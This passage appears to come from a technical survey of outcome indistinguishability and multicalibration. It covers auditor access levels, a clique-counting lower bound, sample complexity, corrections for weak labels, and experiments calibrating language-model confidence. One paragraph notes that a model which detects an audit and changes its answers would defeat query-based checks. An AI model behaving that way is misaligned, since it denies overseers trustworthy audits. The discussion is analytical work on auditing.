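The last distinguisher in the table treats "right" as evidence in medicine and "wrong" as evidence in law, so the two errors that cancelled in the overall check now add up. If p* is 0.9 for medical answers and 0.5 for legal ones, no distinguisher can do better. By the algebra above, the best possible δ is 1 wherever the predictor is too low and −1 wherever it is too high, which gives an advantage equal to the average absolute error, 0.2. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) states that, in general, the largest advantage equals the average absolute error when the test class contains every distinguisher.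 With fewer distinguishers, the largest advantage can be smaller but not larger.

Hu and colleagues use this to choose which errors matter. Their example is a model that tells a self-driving car whether the road is obstructed. A 1% error rate might come from missing leaves or from missing parked cars, and the average doesn't show which. They argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one with 0.1 for both, if the distinguishers test for the serious mistakes. This works only when the tolerance ε is small compared with how often those mistakes can occur. If one image in 200 shows a large obstruction and a model misses every one, the distinguisher "large obstruction present and outcome 1" has an advantage of 0.005, so the model passes at a tolerance of 0.01.

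### What seeing the prediction adds

The distinguishers so far receive a case and an outcome but not the prediction, so they correspond to multiaccuracy. For a fixed predictor, multicalibration amounts to multiaccuracy on smaller sets, such as "legal answers with a stated confidence of 0.7". A supervisor who can't run the predictor needs to see its predictions to identify these sets.

A distinguisher that sees the prediction can output 1 if the case is in the group S, the outcome is 1 and the prediction falls in a particular bin. Its advantage is the share of cases in both the group and the bin, times the calibration error there. If the advantage is small enough for every group and every bin, the predictor is multicalibrated.

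The predictor that assigned 1 to cases with a 70% chance and 0 to cases with a 30% chance was multiaccurate on the whole population. It fails once a distinguisher can see the predictions, because the distinguisher can then output 1 whenever the outcome equals the prediction. That distinguisher outputs 1 on every modelled outcome but on only 70% of the real ones, an advantage of 0.3.

Dwork and colleagues prove the correspondence in both directions. When predictions are rounded to a grid of m values, multicalibration with error ε/4 on groups derived from the distinguishers is enough for OI with tolerance ε. In the other direction, OI with tolerance ε = α²γ/m suffices for multicalibration with error α. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and ten bins, ε is 0.00005. This tolerance is so small because the smallest set checked for multicalibration contains one case in 2,000, and an error of 0.1 on that set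 changes the distinguisher's rate by only 0.1/2,000.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the kinds of access with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either actual outcomes or outcomes modelled by the program, and the program passes if the board's procedure behaves almost the same in both cases.

In no-access OI, the lowest level, the board sees only files and outcomes. In sample-access OI, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient whose file it receives. In oracle-access OI, it can run the program on any patient, real or hypothetical, perhaps to see how the prediction changes for a similar patient who smokes. In code-access OI, it can read the program itself. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it, provided that a board with the code has enough time to run the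 program.

A supervisor of a language model might have any of these levels of access. With only a file of graded answers, the supervisor has no access to the predictor. If the file also records the model's stated confidences, the supervisor has sample access. A supervisor who can submit any question and answer and get back the model's confidence has query access, and one who has the model's weights has code access.

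The advantage of query access comes from choosing queries after seeing the case. Suppose the board can query the program as much as it likes and write down t bits of notes, but loses access before the files arrive. Dwork and colleagues call this the lunchtime version, after a type of attack in cryptography. In principle, this early access adds nothing to sample access. For each possible set of notes, we can write a distinguisher with those notes built in. If the program passes all 2^t of these distinguishers when they see only its predictions for the sampled patients, it also passes the board's original procedure, whatever the board wrote down.

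The definition shows the distinguisher one case at a time, but Dwork and colleagues show that the guarantee extends, with a looser tolerance, to a board that reads hundreds of files together. Suppose a procedure reads 100 files and has an advantage of 0.1. If the real outcomes are replaced with modelled ones one file at a time, the procedure's rate changes by 0.1 in total, an average of 0.001 per file. A distinguisher that sees a single file can get this average advantage by placing its file at a random position among 99 past cases, with real outcomes on one side and modelled outcomes on the other, and running the procedure on the full set. So if the predictor passes such single-file distinguishers at a tolerance of 0.001, no procedure of comparable size that reads 100 independent files can have an advantage above 0.1. Generating the modelled outcomes requires the program's predictions for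 the other patients, so the argument is simplest with query access.

### How large a predictor has to be

As with multicalibration, some predictor passes at every level, and its size need not depend on how complicated p* is. Dwork and colleagues prove this with a version of the repair procedure for multicalibration. Start with 1/2 for every case. If some distinguisher A has an advantage above ε, let Δ be its rate on real outcomes minus its rate on modelled ones, add (Δ/2)δ_i to each prediction, and cut off the result at 0 and 1. The mean squared distance to p* then falls by at least

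$$\Delta\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*_i-f_i)\,\delta_i\big]-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_i^2\big]\;\ge\;\frac{3}{4}\,\Delta^2 ,$$

because the first expectation is Δ itself. The distance is at most 1/4 at the start, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) updates if the supervisor knows each Δ exactly. For ε = 0.1 that means no more than 33.

How much each update adds to the predictor's size depends on the level of access. The table lists sizes that suffice for each level, where s is the size of the largest distinguisher, q is the number of queries it makes, and d is the number of bits in a case's record.

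| The distinguisher sees | Corresponding demand | Size of predictor that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Case and outcome | Multiaccuracy | O(s/ε²) |
| Also the prediction for that case | Multicalibration | O(s/ε²) |
| Also the answers to q queries | | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| The predictor's code | | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

Without queries, each update adds two copies of a distinguisher, one to compute A(i, 1) and one to compute A(i, 0), and a little arithmetic. A distinguisher that needs the current prediction can use the one the predictor has already computed. Each update therefore adds about 3s operations, and 33 updates add about 100s operations.

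This bound isn't directly comparable with the 200,000s that multicalibration needed at α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, because the tolerances measure different things. To guarantee the same multicalibration error through OI, the supervisor would need ε = 0.00005, which makes 1/ε² equal to 400 million. The general procedure is slower because it shifts predictions by half of the advantage, which is tiny when the failing set is small, while the multicalibration procedure corrects the whole gap. For the medical answers, the general procedure's first update would move the confidence from 0.70 to only 0.75, while the multicalibration procedure's would move it to 0.90.

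Letting distinguishers query the predictor makes it much larger. The final predictor doesn't exist yet during construction, so Dwork and colleagues let the distinguishers query the current version in each round. The next version then has to contain those distinguishers, along with a copy of the current version for each query they make. Each update adds two copies of a distinguisher, so if each copy makes q queries, the update multiplies the size by about 2q + 1. With ten queries and 33 updates, the final size is more than 10^43 times s.

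The bound for code access is larger still, because it allows the distinguisher's running time to grow with the length of the code. If the time is proportional to the square of the length, each update roughly squares the predictor's size, and after 33 updates the exponent on d is about 2^33, or more than eight billion. A table with one prediction for every possible record would need 2^d entries, which is smaller than the bound unless a record contains hundreds of billions of bits. The bound shows that the predictor's size can be independent of p*, but the construction is impractical.

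Letting the distinguisher read the predictor's code does not by itself require an enormous predictor. If the distinguisher's running time grows only with the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size about s/ε⁴ is enough, which is 10,000 times s when ε = 0.1. If the distinguisher has time to run the code a few times, the predictor needs to be roughly as large as it does under query access. The enormous bound applies to distinguishers that can analyze the code in ways that take much longer than running it.

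### Why cheap queries can demand an expensive predictor

Dwork and colleagues show that some growth with queries is unavoidable whatever the construction, provided that counting cliques is as hard as computer scientists believe.

A clique is a set of people in a network who all know one another. With n people, checking every set of size k takes about n^k steps. Faster methods exist, but their exponents still grow in proportion to k. Dwork and colleagues divide the cases into m equally common kinds. A case of kind j is a network, and its outcome is a single bit computed from the number of cliques of size j. A standard cryptographic construction ensures that computing the bit is about as hard as computing the number. The network determines the outcome, so p* is always 0 or 1.

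Each kind has its own tester. For the smallest cliques, the tester can do the counting itself and output 1 if the outcome is correct. Real outcomes are always correct, so the predictor can pass only if its modelled outcomes are nearly always correct. Its predictions must therefore be close to 0 or 1, and on the right side of 1/2, for most cases of that kind.

For larger cliques, the tester can check a count that it could not have computed on its own by using the predictor's answers about cliques one size smaller. Suppose Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan all know one another, and Eve knows only Ann and Bob. To count the cliques of size three, the tester asks, for each person, how many pairs among that person's acquaintances know each other. The answers are 4 for Ann, 4 for Bob, 3 for Cat, 3 for Dan and 1 for Eve, for a total of 15. This counts every clique of three once for each of its members, so there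 are 15/3 = 5 of them. In general, a tester can count cliques of size j by asking n questions about cliques of size j − 1 and dividing the total by j. This takes about n³ steps for any j, mostly to write down the n smaller networks.

This works only if the predictor's answers are reliable, and OI doesn't guarantee that they all are. A predictor that passes may still be wrong on a few percent of the networks of each kind, and the tester might query those networks. Dwork and colleagues therefore use a method by Goldreich and Rothblum that computes the count for any network from answers about randomly chosen ones. The method works even if a small constant fraction of those answers are wrong, so a predictor that is right on most networks can be used to get the count reliably for any of them.

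The argument then proceeds one size at a time. If the predictor is right on at least 94% of the cases of kind j − 1, then after the correction the tester for kind j judges an outcome correctly at least 99% of the time. Dwork and colleagues set ε to 1/(100m), and each kind makes up 1/m of the cases, so the tester's acceptance rates for real and modelled outcomes of its own kind can differ by at most 0.01. It accepts at least 99% of real outcomes and therefore at least 98% of modelled ones, so fewer than 3% of modelled outcomes are wrong. A prediction on the wrong side of 1/2 produces a wrong outcome at least half the time, so fewer than 6% of the predictions can be on the wrong side. The predictor is therefore right on at least 94% of kind j, and the errors don't build up from one kind to the next.

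At the highest level of access, a predictor that passes all m testers is right about most cliques of size m. The same correction method can then turn it into a way to count cliques of size m in any network. Running the predictor must therefore take almost as long as counting those cliques, even though no tester takes more than about n³ steps.

A model could count cliques correctly up to size 9 and predict 1/2 for everything larger. A tester who sees only past cases and predictions, and can't count cliques of size 10, has no obvious way to object to those predictions. A tester who can query the model can compute the count for size 10 from the model's answers about size 9 and show that the outcome was predictable. If the model answered questions about size 9 badly, the tester for size 9 would catch it using the model's answers about size 8. The same check works at each smaller size, down to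 one that a tester can count unaided.

The result assumes that, for some constant α above 0, no randomized algorithm can count cliques of size k in fewer than about n^(αk) steps. Nobody has proved this. The main evidence is that a method whose exponent grew more slowly than k would contradict a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to count the solutions of logical formulas. A stronger conjecture, that the best known algorithms can't be improved, implies that counting cliques of size 30 takes at least n^20 steps, or 10^60 when n = 1,000. The matching tolerance is 1/3,000. At the same n and tolerance, and ignoring constants, a predictor of about 10^16 operations would suffice against distinguishers that use about n³ operations and see only the prediction for the sampled case.

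Dwork and colleagues also prove a version under the milder assumption that efficient randomized algorithms can't solve every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory. This version is weaker in other ways, because the tolerance has to shrink as the cases get larger and no efficient process can generate the outcomes.

The general form of the clique result implies that a predictor may need size d^Ω(1/ε), while the construction achieves d^O(1/ε²) for distinguishers of a fixed polynomial size. Dwork and colleagues call their construction optimal in the sense that both sizes are polynomial in d for any fixed ε. But the exponents can be far apart when ε is small, since halving ε doubles the exponent in the lower bound and quadruples the one in the construction. The lower bound also doesn't apply at ε = 0.1, because it requires a tolerance of 1/(100m) for cliques of size m, and counting cliques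 is nontrivial only when m is at least 3, where the tolerance is at most 1/300.

### The case for giving auditors query access

Dwork and colleagues apply this result to the long-running debate over what outside auditors should be able to see of the programs that courts in the United States often use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They write that auditors should "at the very least have query access" to the algorithm, because auditors with that access may be able to run much stronger tests, on the same computing budget, than auditors who have only past predictions.

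The theorem supports that comparison. If the assumption about cliques holds, there are populations and testers for which a small predictor satisfies every distinguisher limited to past predictions, but no small predictor does so when the distinguishers can make queries, even if they use equally little computation. The theorem's tolerance is tiny largely because the cases are divided into m kinds, so it is less of an obstacle in practice than it may seem. If a model gives 1/2 to every case about cliques of size 10, an auditor who looks only at those cases will usually need just ten to see that the real outcomes always agree with the count, while modelled outcomes agree half the time.

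It is less clear whether the comparison applies to courts. The testers in the proof are powerful because an exact rule connects the answer for a large network to the answers for smaller ones, but no such rule connects one defendant's chance of reoffending to another's. An auditor might still learn a lot by changing a defendant's age or address and seeing how the prediction changes, but the theorem doesn't show that this reveals errors that past cases could not. The comparison seems more likely to apply to mathematics and programming, because a supervisor can often break a problem into parts and ask the model about each, though rules as exact as the one for cliques will be uncommon even there.

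Query access gives auditors the additional power that the theorem establishes only if they choose new queries for each case they examine. A regulator who submits a standard set of test cases, writes a short summary and then returns to the files is like the lunchtime board, and in principle gains nothing over sample access. In practice, querying the model first can still help the regulator decide which distinguisher to try. The equivalence works by checking a separate distinguisher for every possible summary, and a summary of only 20 bits gives about a million of them.

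The definition also assumes that the predictor is a fixed function, so an auditor's query gets the same answer as any other user's. If a developer can serve auditors a different version, or a model can detect an audit and change its answers, the tester for size 10 can no longer rely on what the tester for size 9 established. An auditor would need some way to confirm that the system answering the queries is the one in use, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

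Stronger tests also change what a failure means. With sample access, a predictor that fails can always be replaced by one of size O(s/ε²) that passes, so it is reasonable to ask the developer for a better one. With query access, every predictor that passes may require too much computation to run. A court that treated every failure under query access as negligence would therefore sometimes fault a developer for not doing the impossible, though it could still reasonably refuse to rely on the predictions.

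The theorem gives much less support to a demand for the code. Its lower bound carries over to auditors who can read the code and have time to run it, but it doesn't show that they can detect anything that auditors with query access would miss. The theorem also doesn't cover the drawbacks of access, such as exposing a company's product or the personal data behind it. A legislator has to weigh these drawbacks against a benefit that the proof establishes for networks and cliques but that no one has yet demonstrated for defendants or patients.

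## What testing costs in data, computation and labels

Besides access to the model, an audit needs correctly labelled cases and computing time. A modest number of cases is enough to check a very long list of tests, but finding the test that a model fails can take an infeasible amount of computation. Collecting more data doesn't correct consistent mistakes in the labels.

### Checking a fixed list of tests

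Suppose a supervisor writes down a million groups and then collects labelled cases. For each group, let c_i be 1 for the cases in it and 0 for the rest, and let z_i = c_i(y_i − f_i), where y_i is the outcome and f_i the prediction. If the predictor is multiaccurate on the group, z averages about 0. Since z always lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its average over n independent cases can stray from its expected value:

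$$\Pr\big[\,|\bar z-\mathbb{E}[z]|>t\,\big]\le 2e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

The chance that at least one of M such averages strays by more than t is at most M times this. To measure a million averages to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the supervisor needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{t^2}\ln\frac{2M}{0.05}\ =\ 800\times\ln(40{,}000{,}000)\ \approx\ 800\times 17.5\ =\ 14{,}000$$

labelled cases. A single group would need about 3,000 and a billion groups about 19,500, because M appears only inside the logarithm. All the tests use the same cases.

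These averages cover the whole population, so the supervisor can learn little from them about small groups. To measure the gap to within 0.05 in every group that holds 5% of the cases, the supervisor needs about 14,000 cases from each group, or about 280,000 in all. Multicalibration checks even smaller sets. With the tolerances used earlier, the smallest holds one case in 2,000, which raises the total to 28 million.

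The calculation also requires the supervisor to fix the groups and the predictor before seeing the labels. Learning or repairing a predictor from the same labels breaks this condition.

### Learning a predictor that passes

The repair procedure breaks it at every step, because each update changes the predictions and so changes which cases share a bin. The next set it examines then depends on outcomes it has already used. Drawing a fresh sample for every update avoids the problem but is expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give log|C|/(α⁶γ⁶) as the bound for this naive approach, where |C| is the number of groups, and improve it to

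$$O\!\left(\frac{\log|C|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}\right).$$

The improvement comes from differential privacy, which adds noise to each measured average so that no single case influences it much. This keeps the procedure from adapting closely to chance patterns in the sample. For a million groups with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the naive bound is about 880 trillion cases and the improved bound is about 390 million, ignoring constant factors.

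In these bounds α limits the gap in every level set, apart from the exempt fraction of each group. Recent work mostly uses an average instead, the expected calibration error (ECE). For a group S, it adds up the absolute gaps over all predicted values v, each weighted by its share of all cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_S=\sum_v\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c_i\,\mathbf 1\{f_i=v\}\,(y_i-f_i)\big]\Big| .$$

The multicalibration error ε is the largest of these sums over the groups. For the legal answers with a stated confidence of 0.7, half of which are right, the sum has one term, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Setting α = ε/2 and γ = ε in the 2018 bound guarantees a multicalibration error of ε and requires about ε⁻⁷ cases.

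In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) credit Collina and colleagues (2026) with proving that the best possible rate is about ε⁻³, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result covers families in which the number of groups lies between a power of log(1/ε) and a power of 1/ε.

We can see where the exponent comes from by counting tests. A sum of absolute values equals the largest total that we can get by putting a plus or minus sign in front of each term. If the predictor uses about 1/ε different values, there are 2^(1/ε) patterns of signs, and each pattern combined with each group is one test. The logarithm of the number of tests is then about 1/ε + log|C|, and dividing by ε², as in Hoeffding's inequality, gives

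$$\frac{1/\varepsilon+\log|C|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At ε = 0.05 there are 20 values and about a million patterns for each group. Multicalibration therefore needs more cases than a fixed list of tests, largely because it amounts to a far longer list. For any fixed finite list A of bounded tests that take the case and the prediction as input, Noarov and Roth show that about log|A|/ε² cases are enough to learn a predictor that passes, which is the same rate, up to logarithms, as for checking a finished predictor.

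No method can succeed with fewer than about ε⁻³ samples in general, because in some populations the learner must detect many small shifts in probability. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) has the version of the argument that is easiest to follow, though it addresses a more general problem. In this argument, the cases fall into Q equally common kinds, and the true probability for each kind is shifted up or down by about 1/Q. With a suitable small family of groups, a predictor can have an error well below 1/Q only if it gets most of the shifts right. Detecting a shift of 1/Q takes about Q² outcomes of that kind, so all Q kinds together need about Q³. Setting Q near 1/ε gives ε⁻³.

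Until June 2026, the algorithms that reached this rate produced randomized predictors, which choose by chance among several probabilities for the same case. Two identical loan applicants could get different predictions, and an auditor who repeated a query could get a different answer. Making the random choice once for each case and keeping it is harmless if no case recurs often, but otherwise it can ruin calibration. In an example adapted from Noarov and Roth, questions A and B each make up half of the cases, and the model always gets A wrong and B right. For A, the randomized predictor gives a probability of 1/3 that the model is right two-thirds of the time, and 2/3 otherwise. For B, it gives 2/3 two-thirds of the time, and 1/3 otherwise. The model is then right in one-third of the cases given 1/3 and two-thirds of the cases given 2/3, so the predictor is calibrated. Once the random choices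 are fixed, each question has a single prediction of 1/3 or 2/3, and the calibration error is at least 1/6.

Noarov and Roth solve this by estimating an interval for the true probability of each recurring case, with narrower intervals for cases that appear more often. They then restrict the randomized predictor to values near the interval. Fixing its random choices afterwards does little harm, because predictions for common cases have little randomness left and rare cases contribute little to the total error. Their deterministic predictor reaches ε⁻³. The best earlier deterministic method, by Haghtalab and colleagues, needed about ε⁻⁶ when converted to the same measure of error.

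Lu and colleagues extend the lower and upper bounds to predictors of several linked properties of an outcome, such as the mean and variance of the length of a hospital stay. Variance can't be multicalibrated alone. If one kind of patient always stays one day and an equally common kind always stays two, the variance is 0 for each kind but 1/4 for both together, and no prediction of variance is calibrated for all three groups. Predicting the mean as well separates the two kinds. For k linked properties, with k at least 2, the rate is about ε^−(k+2). The error is again an ECE, but each level set now contains the cases that share all k predictions.

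| Result | Predictor | Rate | At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haghtalab and colleagues | Deterministic | ε⁻⁶ | 64 million |
| Collina and colleagues | Randomized | ε⁻³ | 8,000 |
| Noarov and Roth | Deterministic | ε⁻³ | 8,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, two properties | Randomized | ε⁻⁴ | 160,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, three properties | Randomized | ε⁻⁵ | 3.2 million |

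Limiting the average gap to 0.1 inside a group with 5% of the cases requires a tolerance of ε = 0.005, which raises ε⁻³ from 8,000 to 8 million.

### Searching for a failure

Finding the group that fails can take too much computation even when there is enough data to check every group. Suppose each case has 1,000 recorded yes-or-no features, and the class contains every group defined by the values of four features, such as "medical, long, cites a trial, mentions no dose". That makes about 660 billion groups. By the calculation above, 25,000 labelled cases are enough to check them all, but going through the groups one at a time takes more than 10¹⁶ steps. The running time of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' general algorithm is likewise proportional to the number of groups.

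The alternative is to treat the search, known as auditing, as a learning problem. The auditor labels each case with the model's error, y_i − f_i. In the medical and legal example, a right answer gets 0.3 and a wrong one gets −0.7, so the labels average 0.2 on medical answers and −0.2 on legal ones. A rule that picks out a group on which the model fails will correlate with these labels. To look for failures at one level of confidence, the auditor sets the labels to 0 for cases outside that confidence bin.

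A weak agnostic learner is a procedure for finding such correlations. If some rule in the class has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, the learner returns a hypothesis whose correlation is at least τ, a smaller positive number. It is "agnostic" because it doesn't require any rule to fit the labels well, and "weak" because the hypothesis it returns may be only slightly correlated with them.

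The hypothesis h may not be a group in the class, so the supervisor may not learn which group the model fails on, but can still use h to repair the model. If h takes values between −1 and 1, adding τh to the predictions lowers their mean squared distance to p* by at least 2τ² − τ² = τ², so the supervisor needs to call the learner at most 1/τ² times. A fast weak agnostic learner therefore gives a fast way to achieve multicalibration.

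Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, so no method of achieving multicalibration can avoid the search. Suppose someone has a fast multicalibration algorithm and wants to know whether any rule in the class correlates with some yes-or-no labels y, half of which are yes. They can run the algorithm with those labels as the outcomes. If 70% of the labels are yes in a group that holds a tenth of the cases, the predictor f has to average about 0.7 there, so it can't be 1/2 everywhere. Because f is calibrated, cases with higher predictions have a larger share of yes labels, so f itself correlates with the labels. Ignoring tolerances, the average of (f − 1/2)(y − 1/2) is at least 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, so the multicalibration algorithm serves as a weak agnostic learner.

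Agnostic learning is notoriously hard, and the pseudorandom functions mentioned earlier show that a class can be easy to describe but infeasible to search. Suppose the class contains one group for each 128-bit key, made up of the cases on which such a function outputs 1 under that key. A computer can quickly tell whether a case belongs to a given group. If the outcomes are the function's outputs under one secret key, a predictor that always outputs 1/2 fails badly on that key's group, where every outcome is 1. About 74,000 labelled cases would be enough to check all 2¹²⁸ groups, but without the key, no efficient search can find the secret key's group or any other rule that correlates with the outcomes.

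Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude from assumptions of this kind that achieving multicalibration takes at least on the order of |C|^t steps in the worst case, for some constant t above 0. The bound needn't apply to a particular audit. If p* is simple enough to learn directly, for instance, the number of steps no longer depends on the number of groups. Confirming a failure is also much easier than finding one. If someone proposes a rule that defines a group, the supervisor can measure the gap on that group to within 0.05 with about 3,000 fresh cases from it. But a supervisor whose search finds nothing may have missed a failing group, even with enough labelled cases to expose it.

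### When the labels are wrong

Whether a program runs or crashes is a reliable label, but often a supervisor has to judge the answers, and the tests then compare the model with those judgements. Suppose 60% of the answers in a group are right, and the supervisor accepts all the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones. The fraction accepted is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, so a model that is multicalibrated to these labels predicts 0.7. A model that predicts 0.6 is correct but fails the test, and the repair procedure would move its prediction to 0.7. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.7 more precise but does not bring it closer to 0.6.

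A supervisor who knows the rate of mistakes can correct the estimate for them. If a is the fraction of answers accepted, the fraction that are right is (a − 0.25)/0.75, which gives 0.6 here. This works only if the rate holds in the group being tested. If the supervisor accepts half of the wrong answers in this group, a is 0.8 and the correction gives 0.73 instead of 0.6.

Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, develop corrections of this kind for data without ordinary labels. They rewrite each test in terms of averages that the supervisor can observe. For example, the supervisor may have a sample of answers known to be right and another sample of unlabelled answers. Let π be the overall fraction of right answers, and let w be a weight that picks out a bin of predictions. The test for a group and bin becomes

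$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\big[c\,w(f)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[c\,w(f)\,f\big].$$

In the medical and legal example, π is 0.7 and 250 of the 700 right answers are legal, so the first term for legal answers is 0.25. Half of all answers are legal with a stated confidence of 0.7, so the second term is 0.35. The difference is −0.10, the same value that full labels would give.

The supervisor can do without labelled answers if there are two pools with different known fractions of right answers, say 80% and 20%. If legal answers make up 45% of the first pool and 74% of the second, solving two equations gives the share of legal answers among right answers (about 36%) and among wrong ones (about 83%). Another method uses only right answers, but requires the true probability that an answer like each one is right. An answer with a probability of 0.05 then represents 20 similar answers,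 19 of them wrong.

These corrections need numbers that the supervisor may not have. With right and unlabelled answers, an error in π can shift a test's result by the same amount. With two pools, errors in the assumed fractions of right answers can grow by a factor of up to 2/Δ, where Δ is the difference between those fractions. The number of cases needed grows as 1/Δ². If the pools have the same fraction of right answers, they carry no information about which answers are right. The method based on probabilities is the most sensitive to errors. If the smallest probability is 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the probabilities can shift the result by as much as π.

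The first two methods also assume that the right answers in each sample are typical of all right answers, and the method that uses pools assumes the same about wrong answers. The answers that a fallible supervisor accepts and rejects form two pools, so this method could in principle correct the supervisor's mistakes. But a weaker supervisor probably doesn't accept wrong answers at random. If it is fooled mainly by citations of overruled cases, the wrong answers it accepts aren't typical of wrong answers, and the correction will be wrong for answers that cite such cases.

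Futami and Ishida tested the corrections by hiding labels in existing datasets, so they knew π and the makeup of each pool. One task was to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained models on full labels, repaired them using each kind of data, and measured the results with the true labels. The table gives the largest gap in any group and bin, weighted by the share of all cases in that group and bin and multiplied by 100.

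| Model | Before repair | Full labels | Positive and unlabelled | Two unlabelled pools | Positive with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 1.90 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Decision tree | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

For the naive Bayes model, a simple classifier that was initially poorly calibrated, the first two corrections did about as well as full labels. The other models needed no repair because their largest gaps were already below 0.5 on this scale, the level at which the procedure stops. The method based on probabilities still made logistic regression worse, presumably because it estimated gaps that weren't there.

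The estimates were less reliable for the ECE inside the worst group. After the repair with positive and unlabelled data, the decision tree's true error was 7.4 points, but the estimate from the same kind of data was 15.3, probably because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too large. For a logistic regression model trained only on positive cases with probabilities, the estimate was 235 points and the true error was 35. A supervisor would notice that mistake, because an average gap can't exceed 100 points.

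The theoretical guarantee requires about ε⁻⁴ cases from each source, where ε is the largest weighted gap in any single group and bin. The proof requires the estimates to be accurate for every predictor the procedure could reach, rather than using differential privacy. For a million group-and-bin combinations and ε = 0.05, the bound, including constants, is about 1.2 billion cases per source. The census experiment set aside only about 47,000 people for the repair, so the good results in the table don't follow from the guarantee.

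The guarantee also doesn't cover the failures of the probability method. In a simulation with exact probabilities, the method's error shrank with more data, as the theory predicts, but on the census data the probabilities were estimates from another model, a random forest. A supervisor that uses a smaller language model's confidence in place of true probabilities would face the same problem.

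## Multicalibration measured on language models and other systems

The sample sizes in the theorems assume the worst case, and researchers have applied multicalibration to real systems with far less data. They first have to decide how to define the groups, because questions put to a language model don't come with labels such as age or income. They also have to compare multicalibration with simpler methods, since ordinary training or a single correction for all cases may do nearly as well.

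### Confidence in short answers

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) proposed using multicalibration to correct language models' confidence scores. They tested four models of up to 13 billion parameters on six sets of questions, including MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects. In the main experiments, they asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "True", relative to "False", as its confidence. They fitted the correction on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

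The researchers formed groups in two ways. They clustered the questions using a program that places similar texts close together, and they had a language model, StableBeluga2, draw up overlapping categories and sort the questions into them. For MMLU, which already labels each question with a topic, the model simplified the list of topics and the researchers corrected the result by hand. Both methods can assign a new question to its groups before anyone knows whether the answer is right, which is necessary for a repair.

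The table shows the error on some of the MMLU topics, measured as the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the level sets and the models. Linear scaling doesn't use groups. It converts each confidence to log-odds, multiplies by one number and adds another, with the same two numbers for every question.

| Topic | Before | Linear scaling | 2018 procedure | Revised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
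| Law | 0.1263 | 0.0096 | 0.0422 | 0.0085 |
| Medicine | 0.0623 | 0.0070 | 0.0198 | 0.0064 |
| Mathematics | 0.1586 | 0.0252 | 0.0555 | 0.0231 |
| Religion | 0.0888 | 0.0678 | 0.0808 | 0.0643 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.0257 | 0.0322 | 0.0204 | 0.0300 |
| Mean of all 16 topics | 0.0906 | 0.0272 | 0.0413 | 0.0232 |

For law, the revised procedure reduced the typical gap (the square root of these figures) from about 0.36 to 0.09. But linear scaling reduced it to 0.10, and over all 16 topics linear scaling achieved 94% of the revised procedure's improvement. Most of the error was evidently common to all the topics, so one correction could remove it. In the example of 1,000 medical and legal answers, linear scaling would not help, because it applies the same correction to every answer with a confidence of 0.7.

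The 2018 procedure of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues did worse than linear scaling on average. It also had the higher Brier score on all six question sets. Detommaso and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the procedure keeps correcting sets that may contain very few questions. They made three changes:

- The revised procedure corrects larger sets, such as legal answers with a confidence of at most 0.7 instead of exactly 0.7.
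- Within each set, it applies linear scaling instead of adding a constant.
- It stops when the Brier score on held-out questions no longer falls, or when the next set is too small.

The average Brier score over the six question sets was 0.337 before correction, 0.244 after the 2018 procedure, 0.215 after linear scaling and 0.212 after the revised procedure.

Calibration can improve a lot without the confidence becoming informative. On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, the Brier score fell from 0.377 to 0.173, one of the largest drops. The corrected confidence correctly predicted whether the answer was right in 77.8% of cases. If 22.2% of the answers were right, a supervisor could get both numbers by giving every answer a confidence of 0.222, because 0.222 × 0.778 is 0.173. The correction seems to have replaced a badly overconfident score with one that barely distinguishes right answers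 from wrong ones.

The table is a partial test of the repair on groups outside the chosen class. A language model sorted the questions into the groups used for the repair, while the table uses MMLU's own topic labels. These groupings are closely related, so a test on unrelated groups, such as long and short questions, would have been stronger. The test questions also came from the same sets as the repair questions. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't extend to prompts designed to defeat it.

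### Code and questions with several right answers

Groups may matter more for code. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025) compared four multicalibration methods on three function-writing benchmarks, using the newer models Qwen3 Coder, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Multicalibration raised the skill score by 1.03 over the likelihoods the models assigned to their own code, and by 0.37 over ordinary calibration.

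A skill score usually compares a predictor with one that always gives the overall success rate. A score of 0 means the predictor is as good as that constant prediction, and 1 means it is perfect. By that definition, a gain of more than 1 is possible only if the original likelihoods were worse than the constant prediction. A gain of 0.37 over ordinary calibration would lower the Brier score by up to about 0.09, compared with a reduction of 0.002 in the question-answering experiments. Like any overall score, a skill score can hide errors on particular groups.

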